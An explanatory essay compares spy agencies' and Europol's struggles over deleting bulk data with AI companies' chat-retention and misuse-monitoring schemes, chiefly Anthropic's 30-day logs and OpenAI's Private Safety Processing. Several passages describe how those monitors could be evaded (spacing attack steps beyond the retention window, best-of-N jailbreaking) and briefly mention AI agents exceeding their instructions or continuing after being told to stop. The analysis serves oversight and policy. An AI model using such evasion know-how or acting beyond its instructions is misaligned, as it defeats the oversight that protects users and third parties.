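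Other findings in the report are closer to the old problem. MI5 discovered that one covert camera had stayed accessible after its authorization ended. It then reviewed its other cameras and found ten more cases in which a camera had kept taking pictures too long or staff had been slow to cancel the authorization. MI5 restricted access to the extra images and marked them for deletion. MI5 and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also could not find a considerable number of USB sticks, laptops and similar devices, some of which may have held top secret material. Most had encryption or a PIN, which limits the risk from theft, but the agencies can't delete files from devices they have lost.

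IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was about 4 percent lower than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. Its reliance on what MI5 reports has also become harder to defend. In July 2026 an investigation found serious and systemic failures at MI5 in a case where the High Court and the Tribunal had received false evidence, though the case was not about deletion (IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, 2026).

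### Declaring whole datasets relevant

Dutch law set a firmer deadline. A 2017 act required the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD) to judge as soon as possible whether the data they collected was relevant to their work. They had to destroy anything they had not found relevant within eighteen months.

This is manageable for the contents of one suspect's phone but not for a bulk dataset, which the services may get by hacking into a computer and copying an entire database. Suppose the AIVD copies the customer records of an online marketplace in Istanbul, and the accountant is one of two million customers. Spending one minute on each customer would take more than 33,000 hours, or about twenty years of one person's work.

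The Dutch services avoided the eighteen-month deadline by declaring entire datasets relevant, including the data of everyone in them. In its *Toezichtsrapport over het verzamelen van bulkdatasets met de hackbevoegdheid* (2020), their oversight committee, the CTIVD, found the practice unlawful and recommended destroying the datasets immediately. The services had interpreted "relevant" so broadly that it excluded nothing, as the US government did when it argued for collecting every American phone record.

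However, the committee had acknowledged in December 2019 that the deadline was hard for the services to apply to bulk datasets, because these contain too much data to check and stay useful for much longer than other material.

In September 2020 the government took the exceptional step of rejecting the committee's recommendation. It argued that the services had acted lawfully and that destroying the datasets would be irresponsible. It also introduced temporary rules requiring the services to review their bulk datasets periodically.

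### The Dutch order of 2022

The committee's oversight department could only make recommendations, but its complaints department could issue binding decisions. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, filed a complaint in July 2021, and on June 15, 2022, the complaints department ordered the services to destroy five datasets. It held that the government's temporary rules did not make it lawful to keep the datasets beyond eighteen months, and that the services had also carried out the periodic reviews carelessly (CTIVD, 2022).

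The committee's original report covered nine datasets. Two ministers told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie* (2022) that the services had already destroyed the other four by June 2022 because they had no further reason to keep them. So at least some of the data that ministers refused to destroy in 2020 was of no lasting use.

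The services blocked access to the five datasets on the day of the decision and had three months to destroy them, according to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services destroy unlawfully stored information on millions of innocent citizens* (2022). They first extracted the data on people and organizations they had been investigating, which they could keep, and then destroyed the rest. In its closing letter, *De klacht van Bits of Freedom over het handelen van de AIVD* (CTIVD, 2022), the committee described the destroyed data as the great majority of the total.

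The committee learned what percentage of the data the services had kept and how they had chosen it, and it considered the process careful. The method is a state secret, so Bits of Freedom had to rely on the committee's assessment. The order also did not require the services to undo anything they had already done with the data, so an intelligence report based on the accountant's records could remain after the records were deleted.

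### A renewable limit

The ministers concluded from the order that the law did not suit bulk data. A temporary act replaced the eighteen-month rule for bulk datasets, including those the services already held, and took effect on July 1, 2024 (*Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet*, 2025). A minister can now extend a dataset's retention by a year at a time if the services give reasons, and the committee can overrule an extension.

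This is more honest than declaring two million people relevant. Someone has to justify the whole dataset every year, and the committee can make a binding decision without waiting for a complaint. But the services no longer have to decide within eighteen months whether any given person belongs in their files.

The new system has not solved the problem. In 2026 the committee found that too many people had access to bulk data and that the services were keeping it too long and using it for purposes the rules did not allow, according to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in order* (2026). The committee made thirteen recommendations. In a reply published by the upper house of parliament, the Eerste Kamer (2026), ministers promised more internal logging and software that would end a user's access when the permission behind it expired. They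 warned that changing the computer systems would take a long and sustained effort, and MI5's experience suggests that somebody should keep asking when the work will be finished.

### Europol's unsorted files

Europol receives much of its data from national police forces. It may process personal data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects, victims, witnesses and informants (JURIST's *EU data supervisor orders Europol to erase data on individuals*, 2022). But a force might send the entire contents of a seized server, which could include messages from a drug dealer and from thousands of people unconnected to the dealer's crimes. Europol held large datasets that it had never sorted into these categories, partly because of their size (Riehle's *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol*, 2022).

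The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU bodies handle personal data, opened an inquiry into Europol in April 2019 and admonished it in September 2020. Europol made changes, but they did not satisfy the EDPS. On January 3, 2022, the EDPS ordered Europol to erase data about people with no established link to crime (EDPS, 2022). It gave Europol six months to sort each new dataset and a year to deal with the data it already had. Europol's database held at least four petabytes, according to a report by *The Guardian* cited in Privacy-Web's *Uitspraak Europol moet data niet verdachte personen verwijderen*.

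Europol objected that the order would hurt its ability to analyze large and complex datasets for national police. The EU's home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, called the potential risk "huge" (IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations*, 2022). Six months is short for a complicated investigation because a police force may not know which users of a seized server matter to the case until it has analyzed the messages.

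EU lawmakers changed the rules before the year was up with Regulation 2022/991, which took effect on June 28, 2022. It gave Europol up to eighteen months to sort a dataset, extendable to a maximum of three years. Europol could also use unsorted data for as long as it was supporting a specific criminal investigation. Transitional clauses let the authorities that had supplied older data ask Europol to continue using it for ongoing investigations, so Europol could keep much of the data covered by the EDPS's order.

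The European Commission had proposed amending Europol's rules in December 2020, so the new law was not simply a reaction to the order. Still, the EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the transitional clauses, arguing that they retroactively legalized Europol's past practice and undermined the supervisor's independence. In September 2023 the court dismissed the case as inadmissible, without deciding whether the clauses were lawful. It is unclear how much data Europol erased because of the order.

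### How long enforcement took

| Agency | First clear warning | Binding decision | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI5 | Internal document, November 2014 | Commissioner's ruling, April 2019 | 4 years 5 months |
| AIVD and MIVD | Oversight committee's report, August 2020 | Complaints decision, June 2022 | 1 year 10 months |
| Europol | Supervisor's inquiry, April 2019 | Supervisor's order, January 2022 | 2 years 9 months |

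The dates are not fully comparable, because MI5's warning stayed inside the agency while the other two came from overseers. But even the Dutch delay would be very long for an AI company. If a company promised to delete chats after 30 days and its deletion software failed, it would still hold almost two years of chats by the time an overseer as quick as the Dutch one stepped in.

A company could also extend its retention limits, as the Dutch and EU lawmakers did. They had to pass a law in public, whereas a company can often just rewrite its policy. It could guard against this temptation by promising that a longer limit will apply only to chats it collects after the change. Courts can still order a company to preserve chats, whatever its policy says.

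### The case for keeping old data

The agencies' best argument is that nobody can tell in advance which records will matter. The Dutch ministers wrote that bulk datasets help the services study known targets and threats and find hidden ones, and that the data can stay valuable for a long time. The services' oversight committee agreed, even as it called for the datasets to be destroyed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal also accepted that MI5 had obtained intelligence of continuing value from its data.

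The Dutch services extracted the data on known targets, but that does not fully answer this argument. If nobody was investigating the accountant in 2022, the services would have destroyed her records, and they could not check whom she had dealt with if she turned up in a missile-parts network a year later. An AI company that keeps flagged chats and deletes the rest loses the same ability to look back.

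But neither the ministers' letter nor the Tribunal's public judgment includes a count of how often old data led to a discovery, or how old that data was. An AI company could collect this information fairly easily by having its investigators record the age of the oldest chat they needed in each confirmed case of misuse. Those records would not include chats the company had already deleted, so it would also have to keep chats longer for a small random sample of accounts to see what misuse its usual deadline was causing it to miss.

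## Anthropic's 30-day logs for its strongest models

The Dutch services and Europol disputed deadlines of months and years with their overseers, while Anthropic and its business customers have been arguing over keeping logs for 30 days. The argument arose because many of those customers had zero data retention contracts and expected the company to store nothing.

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company keeps all of these models' prompts and outputs for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology. Only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos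 5.2, which came out in November.

The rule changed nothing for people with Free, Pro or Max accounts, whose chats Anthropic already stored. It also didn't apply to older models, so a bank with a zero data retention contract could keep using Claude Opus 4.8 without Anthropic storing any of its data.

Suppose the accountant in Ohio works for a firm with such a contract and wants Fable to check a client's ledger. Her firm must first turn on retention for a workspace, a part of its account with its own settings. The ledger and everything Fable writes about it then stay in the log for 30 days, while the firm's other workspaces still store nothing.

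The research firm Forrester called this a requirement that "overrides existing zero-retention agreements" (*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026)). That is fair, since customers could not use the new models under the old terms. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warned that many organizations had used Fable with zero data retention switched on and wrongly assumed that Anthropic kept nothing. This seems unlikely, because the same article explains that Anthropic's servers reject such requests. So a customer still had to change a setting before anything was stored, whereas the FBI's search tools had the opposite default until 2021.

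### Why Anthropic wants a month of chats

For customers with zero data retention, Anthropic's software used to check each request separately. The company argues that this fails to catch misuse spread across requests that each look harmless. An extortionist might ask in one session for help listing the files on a company's server, in another for help sorting documents by how sensitive they are, and in a third for a firm but polite demand for payment. A systems administrator, a lawyer and a debt collector might each make one of these requests for ordinary work, so the requests look suspicious only when seen together.

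OpenAI describes the problem similarly. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

Anthropic's other main example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5 percent chance of working, there is about a 78 percent chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds.

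This example is a weaker argument for storing chats, because the company could count the requests it blocks from each account and delete the text. That wouldn't work for the extortionist, because the company doesn't know in advance which harmless requests it will later need to connect. The US government made the same argument for keeping Americans' phone records.

The threat is real. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys between sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). But Anthropic does not appear to have published how many attacks it caught only because it had kept earlier chats. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board asked the NSA for that kind of evidence about its phone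 program and found very little.

Stored chats can also protect the customer. If someone steals the accounting firm's login details, the thief's requests appear to come from the firm. Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect unless it can compare new traffic with that customer's normal traffic (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*).

Anthropic says only that it needs the data for "a meaningful period of time", which does not explain why it chose 30 days rather than 10 or 90. An attacker who waits five weeks between steps would never have two steps in the log at once, unless the software had flagged the first. Attackers can also use an older model, though Anthropic would answer that older models are less dangerous.

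### Who can read the logs

Automated systems scan the stored chats. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A person can open a chat only through a "controlled access path", for example after the software flags it for potential harm. Only a small set of approved reviewers can do this, and they cannot alter or suppress the log of their access. Software deletes the chats after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. Eligible organizations can encrypt the data with keys they control and get records of who has looked at it.

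If the software mistook the client's ledger for evidence of money laundering, a reviewer could open it, see an ordinary audit and close the case. But the flag would already have exempted the ledger from the 30-day limit. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, as Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reports. Anthropic does not promise in its help pages to restore the shorter limit once a reviewer clears a flag. The US Treasury had the same problem with bank messages that its analysts had opened and found useless.

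Anthropic has also loosened its description of these safeguards. In June it told customers that its employees could read a chat only if the software had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. It also said that reviewers' tools prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading anything, and that it would keep a chat past 30 days for safety reasons only if the chat was part of an investigation. By July, Anthropic had dropped the word "serious", listed a flag as just one example of a reason for access, and removed the sentence about copying. It had also changed the retention rule so that it could keep a chat past 30 days just because the chat had been flagged.

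The new exception could cover many more innocent chats, because software can flag a chat by mistake, whereas a person presumably has to decide to open an investigation. Anthropic's list of covered models still had the narrower exception in November, which leaves customers with two versions of the rule. The company may only have meant to tidy the wording, and its tools may still block copying.

In June, Anthropic also referred customers to a technical white paper for its threat model, its account of how somebody might steal or misuse the stored chats. According to Forrester, the paper covers how the company uses and protects the data, and when it keeps the data for more than 30 days. By October, the help page no longer linked to the paper. The controls give a rough idea of the threats Anthropic had in mind. Access limits guard against curious employees, the block on copying guards against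 employees who want to take chats with them, and the unalterable log guards against anyone who tries to hide what they did. Customer-controlled keys offer some protection against Anthropic itself.

The help pages do not mention requiring a written reason or a second person's approval before a reviewer opens a chat, though the FBI now requires both for ordinary US-person searches. An access log can show when a reviewer opened a chat without recording whether there was a good reason.

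Nearly everything known about these safeguards comes from Anthropic. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted around the start of September that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Lutkus also noticed that Anthropic said it had "instituted" logging of staff access, and asked whether it had kept such records before. Anthropic had no stored chats from customers with zero data retention, and so no access to log, which means the word may not imply an earlier lapse. The question is harder to dismiss for consumers, because Anthropic had stored their chats for years.

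Amazon's documents describe what happens to the logs on Bedrock, its platform for using models from many companies. They now contradict what Amazon told customers at the launch in June, when it warned that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary" and go to Anthropic (InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026)). At almost the same time, Anthropic told Bedrock customers on its help page that the data would stay in their AWS environment.

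According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now keeps the logs itself for up to 30 days, has its own staff do any human review, and shares nothing with Anthropic. However, Amazon's terms allow its staff to review any request to Fable, not only flagged ones.

### Retention periods compared

Anthropic's rules allow it to keep some chats for longer than 30 days. In 2025 the company began asking consumers whether it could train models on their chats, and it can keep the chats of those who agree for up to five years. If a consumer deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to its privacy policy as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

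| Chats | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos, by default | At least 30 days |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock, by default | Up to 30 days |
| Older Claude models, with zero data retention | Not at all |
| Claude consumer chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude consumer chats, if the user allows training | Up to five years |
| Chats that Anthropic flags | Up to two years |
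| OpenAI models, for businesses with zero data retention | Not at all |
| Most OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock, by default | Up to 30 days, flagged chats only |

OpenAI offers zero data retention on its most capable models, but only to businesses it approves. People with Free, Go, Plus or Pro accounts can't get it. OpenAI says its staff cannot see the conversations of businesses that have it, except where federal law requires.

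The two Bedrock rows are the clearest comparison because the same company holds the data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets the same 30-day maximum for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but Amazon stores all of Fable's traffic and only the flagged part of OpenAI's. Under OpenAI's arrangement, Amazon doesn't store the requests of nearly everyone whose use looks innocent, but it also won't have the extortionist's first two sessions if the software flags only the third.

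The companies also differ in what they may do with the chats they hold. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission, but its promise to consumers is weaker. If the software flags a consumer's conversation for a safety review, Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company use it to improve how it detects violations, including through training, even if the consumer refused to let Anthropic train on their chats. This is a modest form of mission creep, since the new purpose is close to the old one.

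### 11.4 million banned accounts

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, which is the closest thing to a public measure of its monitoring. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the number it had reported for the previous six months.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
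| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Readers can learn almost nothing about the 30-day rule from the figures. Fable 5 was available for only about three days of that half-year, because Anthropic withdrew it on June 12 to comply with a US export control order and restored it on July 1. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons largely unrelated to dangerous requests, such as using Claude from a country where it isn't available, and it doesn't break down the total by reason.

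They also don't give a false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless accounts that Anthropic bans by mistake. The success rate of appeals tripled, which could mean the software made more mistakes or reviewers became more generous. About 96 percent of banned users never appealed. Many were probably guilty or using throwaway accounts, but some may have given up or not known they could appeal. Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, or about 42,000 if every wrongly banned user appealed and won.

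Anthropic says it sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse. About 84 percent of them came from matching uploaded files against known images. Software can check each file as it arrives, so much of this work does not depend on keeping a month of chats.

The published figures don't include how many reviewers Anthropic has, how many chats they opened, how often they agreed with the software, or how many chats the company kept past 30 days. The FBI, which has far more reason for secrecy, publishes a yearly count of the search terms it uses for Americans. Anthropic says it records every time a reviewer opens a chat from a covered model, so it could easily publish that total.

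### Customers who refused

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 the day after the launch while its lawyers studied the new terms, according to a report in The Verge cited by Reuters. It worried that reviewers at a rival company could see customers' data and its own confidential information. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have put the questions in Anthropic's logs. Both were concerned that their secrets were valuable to Anthropic in particular, not that Anthropic wanted to spy on ordinary users, so a promise that only a few of its staff could read the secrets did little to reassure them.

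Amazon's customers had a different complaint. Many had chosen Bedrock because the companies that made the models never saw their data, and a German user wrote on Reddit that the change would be a "deal breaker". Healthcare companies had signed the contract that US law requires before a supplier can handle patients' records, but with Amazon, not Anthropic. European customers worried that US authorities could demand the stored chats.

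Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected to how Amazon introduced the change. Customers could block data sharing across their whole organization, but Amazon explained how in a subsection of its documentation, not in the announcement. Farris wrote that the new capability "got a megaphone" while the guardrail "didn't even get a footnote". Anthropic's opt-in rule also protects a customer only if the right person makes the choice. InfoQ wrote that a security team might not notice that an employee had switched retention on, because the system recorded changes to the setting in a different place from other Bedrock activity.

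*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would violate the GDPR and other privacy rules. This overstates the GDPR's restrictions, since it allows a company to store personal data for a necessary and stated purpose. But a law firm may owe its clients more secrecy than the GDPR requires, and it would have to explain to them why an outside reviewer might read their files.

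In an August risk report, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". OpenAI announced within about a week that it would keep offering zero data retention.

Anthropic partly gave way on September 1, saying it would let business customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software could still scan them. This option entered public testing in November. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention for internal work.

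The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with the August report. If storing chats for a month was essential, some customers used Anthropic's strongest generally available models through the autumn without an essential safeguard. Anthropic can reply that a large bank is unlikely to plan an extortion campaign, and that Anthropic's software still checks each request as it arrives. But the company had also warned that criminals steal such customers' login details. It can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse, but it would have to detect that misuse without a month of stored chats to search.

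## Monitoring without company staff reading the logs

Many businesses that disliked Anthropic's 30-day rule objected to outside reviewers as much as to the storage. OpenAI and Anthropic have each built software that examines a customer's chats across many sessions while showing the AI company's staff little or nothing of what it finds. Anthropic's older tool, Clio, reports how large numbers of people use its models without showing individual chats to the people using the tool.

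### What OpenAI learns

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, 2026, for business customers with zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), these customers' chats stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the chats itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

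In both arrangements, OpenAI's software analyzes related chats together. When it detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected activity but none of the text, and uses this information to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and can compare it with its own records. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal and choose which chats to share as evidence.

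The one exception is images that OpenAI's software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images and has staff review them, even if the customer has zero data retention, because US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

OpenAI began rolling out the system on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of the implementation guide by the consulting firm Convective. The system stores a prompt and its response only when a classifier, a program that scores text for danger, refers them for further review or when a sampling policy selects them. It encrypts the record and writes it to the customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage, where the customer must keep it for at least 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but it cannot decrypt a record with its key alone if the customer has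 turned on its own keys.

The customer now holds up to a month of sensitive chats that it might otherwise never have stored, and has to protect them from thieves and its own curious staff. Convective points out that most compliance teams don't expect this when they read "zero retention".

OpenAI also promised a technical white paper for September, and by late November its developer documentation was referring customers to one. A white paper is a company's own account of its design, so outsiders need some other way to confirm that the running software matches it.

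In the same documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for a model from specific customers after notifying them in writing. Under an arrangement called Private Retention, OpenAI then keeps the customer's chats in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and staff may read them only if the law requires it. Under another, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep the chats its software flags and have staff read them.

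OpenAI may impose Safety Retention only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". But once it does, staff can review anything the software flags as a possible violation of OpenAI's usage policies or the customer's contract, which cover much more than severe risks. The August announcement told customers that staff would not get access to their content even when the software flagged it. That is still true under Private Safety Processing, but OpenAI can move a customer out of it. The advance notice is fair to an honest customer, but it also gives a dishonest one time to stop or switch to another company's model.

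### Anthropic's flags go to the customer

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was in public testing by November 24, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest American banks. Many of these customers accepted that a person should check what the software flags, but wanted one of their own employees to do it. Banks and law firms already have staff trained and cleared to see privileged documents or confidential financial information. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market.

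The customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account and decides who can open them. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the most recent traffic. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. It can also catch an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

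When the software finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can retrieve. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the chats. The companies don't use the chats to train models or classifiers, which is a stronger promise than Anthropic makes to consumers whose chats it flags. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the checks itself, and the data never leaves its environment.

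Fully automated review, customer-owned storage and customer-managed keys are separate options that a customer has to choose individually. A firm that moves its logs to its own storage but overlooks the review setting may not get the arrangement it intended.

Anthropic has not said how long the rolling window is, so customers can't tell how far apart an attacker would have to space the steps to avoid detection. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement mentions the customer's keys, access policies and audit logs, but not deletion dates. If a customer could delete its chats after a week, an attacker would have to wait only eight days between steps. OpenAI avoids this problem by making customers keep each stored record for 30 days.

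### Following a stolen login

Suppose a thief steals a login from the accounting firm in Ohio and uses it to carry out the extortionist's plan in three sessions: listing files, sorting documents and demanding payment.

If the firm uses OpenAI's system, the software checks the first request when it arrives. Listing files is ordinary work, so the classifier may not flag it. In that case, the system stores the request only if the sampling policy selects it. The same may happen with the second request. By the time the demand for payment looks suspicious, the system may have no record of the earlier requests to connect it to. If the policy sampled one request in twenty at random, it would keep both earlier requests in only one case in 400, on average.

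That may be too pessimistic. The classifier could refer chats that are only slightly odd, and OpenAI could keep enough information in its index to link them. But Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behavior over time unless it retains some information over time. How well OpenAI's system works therefore depends on how much it retains about requests that looked harmless.

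If the software does connect the sessions, OpenAI learns that the account may be involved in, for example, a severe cyber threat, and can suspend it. The firm's staff can open the stored chats, notice that the accountant was on vacation when somebody wrote them, and cancel her login. They can then show OpenAI the relevant chats to get the firm's service back.

If the firm uses Anthropic's system, all three sessions should be in the firm's own storage, provided they fall within the window. The software creates a Safety Case, and the firm's staff look up the chats and cancel the login without anyone at Anthropic having to act. This works well for a bank with security staff on duty all night, but a twelve-person accounting firm may not open the Safety Case until Monday.

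| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the chats | The customer | The customer |
| Which chats the software can compare | Stored records, which are referred or sampled chats | Recent traffic, within a window of unpublished length |
| Who runs the software | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their own platforms |
| What the AI company's staff receive | Category and severity | No chats; Anthropic has not said what else |
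| Who can read the chats after a flag | The customer | The customer |
| Who decides what happens next | OpenAI and the customer | The customer |

The last row is incomplete. Anthropic can presumably still suspend a customer that breaks its terms, but its announcement does not explain how it would learn of the violation or what it would do if a customer ignored a flag.

### When the customer is the suspect

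If no one stole anything and the firm's owner is the extortionist, Anthropic's system gives the Safety Case to the owner, who can throw it away. When Congress left phone records with the phone companies, those companies had no stake in whether a particular caller was a terrorist, whereas an AI company's customer may be the suspect.

Anthropic partly addresses this problem by still checking each request separately and offering the system only to eligible organizations. A large bank wants to catch a thief or rogue employee behind the misuse as much as Anthropic does.

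Their interests differ when the victim is a third party. If a bank's AI agent breaks into another company's database, the bank finds out first and may prefer that nobody else finds out. Anthropic's announcement mentions no duty for the customer to inform the victim or Anthropic.

OpenAI is better placed here because it gets its own signal and can suspend the owner's account, but it has to decide without seeing the chats. The owner might say that the three sessions were part of an authorized security test and share only the chats that support that claim. OpenAI's index should at least show that other records exist, so staff could ask for them. If the owner refuses, OpenAI must either restore service to someone who may be a criminal or, because of a category and a severity score, cut off someone who may be a law firm's client receiving confidential advice.

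A law firm that is wrongly flagged may have to disclose a client's papers to clear its name on appeal, which is what it wanted zero data retention to prevent. The appeal is voluntary, but the firm has little choice if its AI service has stopped working.

False alarms are likely to be common because real misuse is rare. Suppose a bank's employees hold a million sessions, of which 100 involve serious misuse. If the software catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one innocent session in a thousand, it will produce about 1,090 flags, about 92 percent of them false. Neither company has published its real error rates. Gogia thinks zero data retention has moved the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it, and at the error rates in this example that burden could be heavy.

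The customer's staff will also read many innocent chats while they investigate. The accountant may have asked the model about her divorce during a lunch break. Under the older form of zero data retention, the AI company discarded that question after answering it. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the question is stored in her employer's cloud account, and her employer decides who may open it. Anthropic describes its system as combining "the privacy of zero data retention" with better detection. That fairly describes her employer's privacy from Anthropic, but the accountant might prefer to have a stranger at Anthropic read her question rather than her boss.

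Employers could often already record their workers' AI use, and they have legitimate reasons to watch for leaks and fraud. But the new logs make it easier for monitoring to expand from detecting cyberattacks to tracking office gossip. An AI company could reduce this risk by requiring customers to record who opens a log and why.

### Software that outsiders cannot inspect

Customers know the broad categories the software looks for, but not the tests it applies. Anthropic lists cyber and biological weapons work and stolen logins. OpenAI describes people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as research. It also describes agents that continue after someone has told them to stop. A company could later add a category, such as leaks to journalists, and the accountant would see no difference in the product.

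Companies have good reason to keep their exact tests secret, since a criminal who knew which combinations of requests raised a flag could avoid them. The US Treasury makes the same argument about its searches of bank data. The categories are much less useful to criminals, so a company could publish each one, with the date it was added and the number of flags it produced, without revealing the tests.

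Outsiders also have to trust that staff can't read the chats, even if the stored copies are encrypted. In an ordinary data center, the model and the monitoring software can only process a prompt in unencrypted form, so the readable text exists on the provider's computers for at least a moment. A company could change its software to copy the text at that point. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could check its claim to trace patterns without any employee reading the chats.

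In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure, proposes backing up these promises with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program inside a protected part of a computer's chip, which is meant to keep even the computer's administrator from looking in. Remote attestation lets the chip prove to a distant customer which program it is running. The customer could then withhold its keys unless the program matched a version that independent experts had examined.

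This would be much stronger than a written policy, though it would not prove that the approved program was good. If the experts had approved software that sent OpenAI whole sentences as "signals", the chip would still confirm that it was running the approved software. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a company may need to change its classifier within hours of discovering a new attack, while a careful outside review could take weeks.

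Outsiders could also test the monitoring without reading any real customer's chats. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess the company's monitoring systems, its safeguards and its models' alignment. Assessors like these could run the extortionist's three sessions from a test account, first a day apart, then a week, then 29 days, and report how often the software connected them. They could also run similar but innocent sessions to measure false flags.

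### How Clio summarizes chats

Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are meant to find misuse by a particular customer. Anthropic built Clio, which it described publicly in December 2024, mainly to learn what people in general use its models for. Clio's software reads the chats, and analysts see descriptions of large groups of them.

Suppose the chemistry teacher's question about cleaning products is one of a million chats that Anthropic gives to Clio.

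1. A Claude model writes a short summary of each chat, with instructions to leave out personal details. The teacher's might become "The user asks which household cleaning products produce toxic gas, for a lesson on lab safety."
2. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A clustering program then puts nearby summaries in the same group.
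3. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description, such as "Plan school science lessons".
4. Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts or chats, because a group of three might describe somebody recognizable.
5. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information and removes any that fail.
6. Claude arranges the groups into broader ones, so an analyst can start at "Education" and work down to science lessons.

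Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial multilingual chats with known topics. Clio recovered the correct mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. That is a good result for measuring common uses, but it doesn't show that Clio could detect one extortionist among a million users. Clio's minimum group size makes such detection unlikely.

Anthropic also had Claude rate how much private information remained at each stage, and it found very little in the final descriptions. This evidence is limited because a model that missed a revealing detail when writing the summary might also miss it when grading. For example, "a mayor with a rare blood disease" contains no name but could identify someone in a small country.

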